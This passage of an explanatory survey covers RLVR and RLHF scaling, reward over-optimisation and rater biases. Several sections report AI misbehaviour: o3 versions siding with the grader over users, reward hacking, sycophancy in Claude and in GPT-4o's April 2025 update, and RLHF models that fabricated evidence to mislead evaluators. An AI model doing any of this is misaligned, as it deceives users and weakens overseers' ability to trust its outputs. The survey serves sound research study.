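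*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite result on chains of algebra problems. Although the model had all the separate skills, reinforcement learning brought no improvement on the chains unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that reinforcement learning could create combined strategies, but only after the model had mastered each skill individually. Mastering the separate skills seems necessary, but whether it is sufficient depends on the task.

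Greater reliability alone can also have large effects. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long solutions fail because the chance of an error grows with each step. If a solution takes 200 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 13% of the time. In a narrow sense the 90% model already had the ability, since it could perform every step, but nobody could have used or detected that ability with any realistic number of attempts, k.

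This resolves much of the disagreement. The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' claim that ordinary RLVR mainly redistributes probability and often makes the model lose some of its rarer solutions. It doesn't support the further claim that redistribution can't help a model solve new problems, because a large enough increase in reliability can make long problems solvable for the first time.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

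Pretraining loss keeps falling slowly as data grows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that gains from reinforcement learning follow a different shape, an S-curve that levels off:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after using compute C, R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times C_mid.

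"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU hours. The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. The paper also compared its training recipe with several published ones on the same kind of model. Its own recipe had the highest estimated ceiling, a pass rate of 0.61 with unlimited training, measured on held-out problems from the training collection. Repeated runs put the margin of error at about 0.02.

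The ceiling is specific to a model, recipe and set of problems, and several changes raised it. Calculating the final layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Longer answers and larger batches raised it too. A larger model with 17 billion active parameters performed better still, and exceeded the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Data order and several other details mainly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling.

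More pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more effective. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that models with a lower pretraining loss reached higher scores after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more data improved faster. They saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute, but starting from a weakly pretrained model was never worthwhile. RLVR therefore makes a good text corpus more valuable and doesn't replace it.

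### New results in mathematics

All of these experiments use problems with known answers, but in 2026 AI models also produced results that no training text could have contained. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

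In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

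These results rule out the idea that a model trained on human text can only return what people have already written. They are weaker evidence about RLVR. OpenAI is publicly known to use reinforcement learning for its reasoning models, and according to Khatri and colleagues, it used more than ten times as much compute for it in o3 as in o1. It is reasonable to infer that the models behind the new proofs received still more. It is harder to infer how much reinforcement learning contributed to the proofs, as opposed to better pretraining or more computation spent on the problem itself. Measuring this would require giving the same problem to the same model before its reinforcement learning, with a comparable budget for attempts, and outsiders can't do this with an internal model.

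The proofs are also compatible with sharpening, because a base model assigns some tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct proof. If training raised that probability from one in many billions to a level where a laboratory could find the proof by sampling, Yue and colleagues might call it selection, but mathematicians still gained a new theorem. Describing the result as a new theorem is more useful for judging how far synthetic data can raise capability.

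Lean can also confirm that a new formal proof is correct without anyone knowing the answer in advance, so a developer can add the proof to the training set with little risk of teaching the model an error.

### Where rewards are missing or misleading

No program can check most writing, advice or strategy the way Lean checks a proof. Developers can have a model grade such work against a written rubric, but then the quality of the reward depends on the grader. Training on checkable tasks might also improve a model's other work, but so far the gains don't carry over reliably. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics and programming, one model improved while the other got worse.

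Problems that are too hard for a model yield no reward to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the current model could solve. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

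That is a large effect from teaching on about 60 problems. It also fits the earlier contrast between RLVR and distillation, since the teacher supplied the new ways of reasoning and reinforcement learning made them reliable. A developer at the frontier would need people to write those solutions, or another way to break hard problems into easier ones.

Verifiers can also reward the wrong thing. Many check only the final answer, so a model can earn a reward for faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that base models' scores improved on every test when any correctly marked answer in a solution was accepted. Part of the apparent improvement in reasoning after a short RLVR run therefore comes from presenting answers in the expected form more often.

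Over a long training run, a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, even when users want something else. This is hard to detect because graders and users usually want the same thing. A model that writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers may do so because it assumes users prefer that style too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two motives by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that described the grader as wanting one thing and the users or developers as wanting another. They then observed whose preference the models followed.

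They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. The result comes from a single run, and safety training might change it, but it suggests that the problem grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. A rising reward would not reveal the problem, because siding with the grader also earns high rewards. Learned reward models have a related weakness, since training can raise the scores they give while the answers get worse.

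### Selection without a verifier

Without a verifier, a developer can still filter generated data by the model's own confidence. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can prevent model collapse under certain conditions, even if all the training data is synthetic.

Preventing collapse is a more modest goal than making progress. A filter based on the model's own confidence adds no outside information, so it can remove low-confidence answers but not high-confidence errors. Song and colleagues found that self-judged improvement stops within two or three rounds, which suggests a limit to how much such a filter can add in practice. The guarantee against collapse also depends on how well confidence tracks correctness.

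Users also filter a model's outputs when they choose which ones to keep or publish. Suppose an image generator shows each user two pictures, the user keeps one, and the next model trains on the pictures that users kept. If 10% of the pictures are of a kind that everyone prefers, the next training set will contain 19%, because a pair includes at least one of them 19% of the time. The share grows to 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% over the following four rounds.

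Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. When a model trains repeatedly on outputs that people have selected, the average reward, a measure of how much people like the outputs, rises towards its maximum. Unlike the model's own confidence, these choices add information from outside the model, but that information is about what people like. If users prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, wrong answers take over just as quickly as right ones would. Ferbach and colleagues also showed that adding real data in each round keeps the loop stable, which limits how far users' choices can shift the model.

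## What preference comparisons teach a model, and how fast the gains shrink

For tasks that no program can check, such as giving advice or writing stories, developers ask people which of two answers is better and train the model on their choices. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can change a model's behaviour a great deal with little data. But the gains from adding more data shrink quickly in most experiments that have measured them.

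### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
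2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and reinforcement learning changed it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a judge prefers A:

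P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −ln P, where P is the probability it gives to the choice a person made. Only differences between scores count, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The labels are also relative, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that the preferred answer may be wrong as long as it is better than the alternative.

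In the third step, the language model learns to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where y is its answer to prompt x, π is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and π_ref is the probability that it gave before the third step. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving away. Developers add the penalty because the reward model learned mostly from the starting model's answers, and its scores may be unreliable for very different ones.

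Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where every statement should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. RLHF also made the model worse at reading comprehension and at translating French, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of this loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the third step.

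### How little one label carries

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand and the judge never makes a mistake. If random errors flip a fraction e of the labels, each carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. When errors flip a quarter of the labels, this comes to about 0.19 bits, so a developer needs at least five such labels to learn as much as from one perfect label.

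InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. If all their disagreements were independent random errors, each contractor would have been wrong about 16% of the time, and each label would have carried about 0.36 bits of information. A reward model that had learned the true ranking would have matched 84% of the labels. The actual reward models matched about 72%, or 70% for contractors whose labels they had not trained on. This calculation overstates how informative the labels are, because people also differ in taste and make systematic errors that more labels don't cancel out.

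Comparisons from the same ranking also overlap. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but they can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if the contractors had ranked nine answers every time without error, their 33,000 rankings would have contained about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 13,000-word text file.

Some developers collect more detail than they use. Lambert describes a form on which people rate their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Each rating could carry up to three bits, but developers reduced it to one bit before training the reward model. Even a smaller contract with a data company to collect preferences costs around $500,000.

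Even a few bits of feedback can change a model greatly if it already has the abilities people want. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely ways of behaving takes only ten bits, and a preference such as "answer the question directly" applies to almost every prompt. The KL penalty makes RLHF a form of selection as well. The best possible result under this penalty follows the same formula as sharpening. High-scoring answers become more common, but the model can't give an answer that the starting model would never write.

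InstructGPT's labels seem to have taught it mostly when to use abilities it had learned in pretraining. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good behaviour, so careful prompting could already produce part of the improvement. InstructGPT also answered questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but needed more careful prompting.

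### How a rising score can make answers worse

A reward model fitted to limited data makes mistakes, and a language model that trains against it for long enough will learn to exploit them. Its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers stops improving or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how optimising a language model against a reward model affects its answers. Using human judges would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large one scored its answers.

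They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. This moves the output by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. The alternative was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the judge's score, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

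Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Here a describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and b how strongly the reward model's mistakes lower their quality later. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

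Random errors in the reward model can't explain the decline by themselves. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing answers with higher scores then raises average quality by half as much as it raises the average score, so quality never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra length stops helping.

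With larger reward models, quality peaked higher and began to decline later. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many labels brought a substantial benefit, but training on the same labels four times brought none. A larger language model gained less from the same reward model because it began with better answers, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

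The KL penalty stopped training earlier but did not improve the answers at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Training directly on comparisons, without a reward model, does not avoid overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

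Fresh labels help more. If developers divide training into k rounds and fit a new reward model to new comparisons in each, the formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × ln k, assuming a and b stay the same. Each doubling of k would then add the same amount. In simulations with a stand-in judge, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

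### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. It is based on a mathematical model in which RLHF amounts to picking the best answer from a pool.

Each answer in the pool has a true reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A judge has compared M pairs, which someone chose without knowing the prompt or the rewards. The trained model uses these labels to pick a suitable answer, but its KL divergence from a starting model that knows nothing about the rewards can be at most K. Its average gain over the starting model is then at most

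σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part of the bound that depends on the labels comes from counting answers:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those brings no gain on average.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt.
3. Even with perfect knowledge of their rewards, the model can do no better than pick the best of them. Call its gain Z, or zero if no compared answer is better than average.

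For any positive number t, the bell curve implies that the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side has its minimum, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), at t = √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))/σ. The limit from the KL divergence follows similarly. A standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2, whose minimum over t is σ√(2K).

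A developer can come close to this bound by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which produces a full ranking. The model then picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. When M and K are large, the bound is at most about 1.4 times the gain from this method. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain grows in the same way when labels are noisy, because errors average out when each answer takes part in many comparisons.

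In this model, the gains shrink because exceptional answers are rare, and they would shrink even if the judge never made a mistake. The bound also implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the limit is tighter than that, the developer leaves some of the labels' value unused, and if it is looser, the model can over-optimise.

The proof assumes that a label gives no information about answers outside the comparison. Real reward models generalise, so after training on many comparisons they can score an answer that nobody has judged. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that RLHF must follow this curve.

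To test the curve, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They took 1,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot-comparison site and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 600 answers to each. They divided the answers into separate pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts as the dataset grew. Each reward model selected among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average score the judge gave at any strength of selection.

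They fitted four curves to the results, each with an adjustable intercept and slope. The table shows how much of the variation each curve explained (R²) when they reweighted answers by the exponential of their score, as ideal RLHF would:

| Reward model | Labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
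| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Best-of-n sampling gave similar results. The noise was considerable, since it reversed 33.6% of the labels.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the choice between √(ln M) and ln M is much less certain. For the smallest reward model, the two curves fit about equally well, and ln M fit slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger models with exact labels, √(ln M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin.

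Growth is slow on either curve. When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rises only 1.4-fold. Going from 300,000 to 3 million would raise it by less than 9%. The gain itself may not change by these percentages, because the fitted curves have an intercept, but we can still compare increases. Those 2.7 million extra comparisons would add about 30% as much as the improvement between 600 and 300,000 on the √(ln M) curve, and 37% as much on the ln M curve.

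No person labelled any of these comparisons, and the researchers selected among existing answers instead of training a language model. They also fixed the pairs in advance. A developer could instead use early labels to decide what to compare next, though this would help only modestly in their mathematical model. With M comparisons, a knockout tournament can find the best of M + 1 answers, while comparing every pair covers only about √(2M) answers. But the curve is so flat that the extra answers increase the gain by a factor of 1.4 at most. Choosing comparisons as labels arrive could help more in practice, because a real reward model can also learn about answers outside the comparison.

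### More data or better data

Developers can also add prompts to the reinforcement-learning step, which requires no new labels if the reward model stays the same. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Does RLHF Scale?* with more than 200,000 prompts and GLM4, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then barely changed, although the reward kept rising.

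Using a larger reward model or sampling more answers helped only a little. With four sampled answers per prompt, RLHF raised the average score on five tests from 50.7% to 52.3% with a reward model of 9 billion parameters, and to 53.5% with one of 32 billion. Sampling 16 answers instead of four added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger. When Hou and colleagues kept the 32-billion-parameter reward model and increased the language model from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, the gain from RLHF on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9%.

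These results are only partly about human preferences, because the reward models also learned from labels that marked answers as correct or incorrect, and most of the tests measured reasoning. When Hou and colleagues trained a reward model on mathematics problems, adding new problems improved it more than adding solutions to the same ones, and its performance kept rising almost linearly with the number of problems.

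A ByteDance study suggests why more prompts often don't help. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the language model's answer higher than a reference answer. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score.

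They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the language model could still improve and had not learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. Adding these to the original million prompts worked better than training on the original million alone, while keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts worked less well than keeping 10%. For a model with about 150 billion parameters, the selection raised the average score on a hard test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Starting the training with programming and mathematics raised it to 35.4. Human judges gave the combined method a score of 67.6, compared with 64.4 for ordinary training (p = 0.01).

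The order of tasks matters because some rewards are harder to exploit than others. In the ByteDance runs, performance on tasks with a verifier kept improving throughout training. On tasks where the reward model could compare answers with a known solution, performance improved until about step 2,800, and on tasks without one, it improved only until about step 2,100. Training on checkable tasks first lets a developer make more progress before over-optimisation sets in.

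Developers can also get more from each label by choosing which answers to compare. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model write 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model with 100 slightly different scoring heads then estimated which answer would win each possible comparison, and the researchers requested a label for the pair on which the heads' estimates differed most. They updated both the Gemma model and the reward model after every 64 labels, so later comparisons used answers from the improved Gemma model.

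For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, Asghari and colleagues' method picked the responses "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison, because a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have taught the reward model almost nothing. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They also predict that a million labels would match a billion with ordinary RLHF, but this extrapolates the ordinary RLHF curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they tested. On a curve as flat as the one Aouad and colleagues found, even a large saving in labels may correspond to a small difference in quality.

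The labels again came from a stand-in judge, a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The same judge measured the results, so the experiment would not have shown whether some of the improvement came from exploiting the judge's mistakes. Real preference data also needs more cleaning than simulated data does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of reward models, collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million after checks by people and by models that followed human preferences.

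### What happens with human votes

The largest public test with human judgements uses votes that people cast for other reasons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other data.

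More votes made models of every size steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors or irrelevant text. On questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test as the data grew, while the smallest improved on none. But on tests of which answer people liked better, including choices by chatbot users and trained annotators, more votes brought no improvement at any size and sometimes made the predictions worse.

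Length explains part of this. Early in training, the reward model was right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer and only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, which lowered its scores on tests whose judges liked long answers. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted people's choices better than one with 7 billion, but more votes still did not help. They suspect that forum voters and the test judges want partly different things.

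The votes were more useful as preparation for training on ordinary preference data. This table shows how often the 72-billion-parameter model predicted the choices of chatbot users after fine-tuning on three datasets:

| Comparisons used for fine-tuning | Without the forum votes | With the forum votes first |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| About 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| About 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

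The forum votes helped least when there was already plenty of other data. Without the votes, using more than 100 times as many comparisons raised accuracy by only 3.4 points. The datasets also differ in source and quality, so these numbers don't cleanly measure how gains grow with human labels. Outsiders would struggle to measure this because, according to Lambert, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with its collection methods as of 2026.

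## Where human judgement misleads training

Even when judges are right on average, extra comparisons bring only slow gains. They cancel out random mistakes but not mistakes that judges share, as with extra labels from a teacher model.

Suppose raters choose between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one, and 60% of them prefer the confident one. A larger panel makes the wrong result more certain:

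| Number of raters | Chance that most of them prefer the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

If 60% of raters preferred the right answer, the same percentages would be the chances of a correct verdict. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell which case applies. A reward model fitted to those labels would score the confident answer about 0.41 points higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. More labels would only make that estimate more precise.

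### Confidence and length

Raters seem to trust confident text too much. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, while another group marked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

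They then gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and compared the crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 texts for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also correlated (0.68), but that is weaker evidence because good answers may simply sound more confident.

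The careful checks suggest that better-prepared raters would fix part of this problem. But the researchers treated their own judgements as the standard and did not train a model on the better labels to see whether it became more accurate.

A bias towards longer answers is easier to correct because software can measure length. Model judges can have this bias, like the reward models trained on forum votes. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that model judges favoured longer answers in creative writing and agreed with people less when people preferred the shorter answer.

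Developers still have to deal with answers that grow longer without becoming correspondingly more useful. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, reports this problem during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and adds a length penalty to the reward model's score in the RLHF stage. The growth began before that stage, so human preferences can't be the whole explanation. A length penalty also doesn't make a short answer correct.

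### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences were responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred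 by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually beat the sycophantic answer, but lost to it 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They apparently couldn't tell which answer was true. Flattery can't explain their choices, because they were judging replies to somebody else.

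Agreement is often the right response, of course. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by grading whether each user's claim was valid. They compared how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative and how often it was less so, in three sets of human comparisons:

| Dataset | Judges | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
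|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining themselves as the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Chatbot users | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and in the first two datasets it was about 14 points on valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. But a model might still learn from such data to agree in general, and the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is large. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking and rebalancing the data by validity before training, but they didn't train a model to test this.

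Correcting the preference model helps somewhat. Sharma and colleagues made a "non-sycophantic" version of the Claude 2 preference model by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation it scored. Selecting answers with this version produced less sycophancy than using the original, but both did much worse than a judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, when the best of 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model was selected, about 75% of the answers selected with the original preference model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected with the truthful judge.

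More recent models vary widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the models. Some developers have evidently almost eliminated it on tests of this kind, though the comparison doesn't show how. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, so sycophancy also depends on the information a model has about the user.

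### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Four days later the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't publish an experiment that isolates the new signal, so how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

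Before release, some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so the company released it. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied largely on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal encouraged.

OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback to the earlier version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

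### Answers that convince without being correct

If raters can't find an error, training may reward a model for hiding it better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real evaluators on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF, then gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, or ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

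| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the tests that evaluators made up.

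The reading results now look much less reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

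Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings using a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original authors told them that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often have limited information too. That is true of some human evaluation, but few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer.

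Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and think this has happened in real products. So the evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

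More time might help evaluators. The reading dataset's answer key comes from people who had no time limit, so careful readers can get these questions right. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so they can't say how much of the effect would remain with a longer one.

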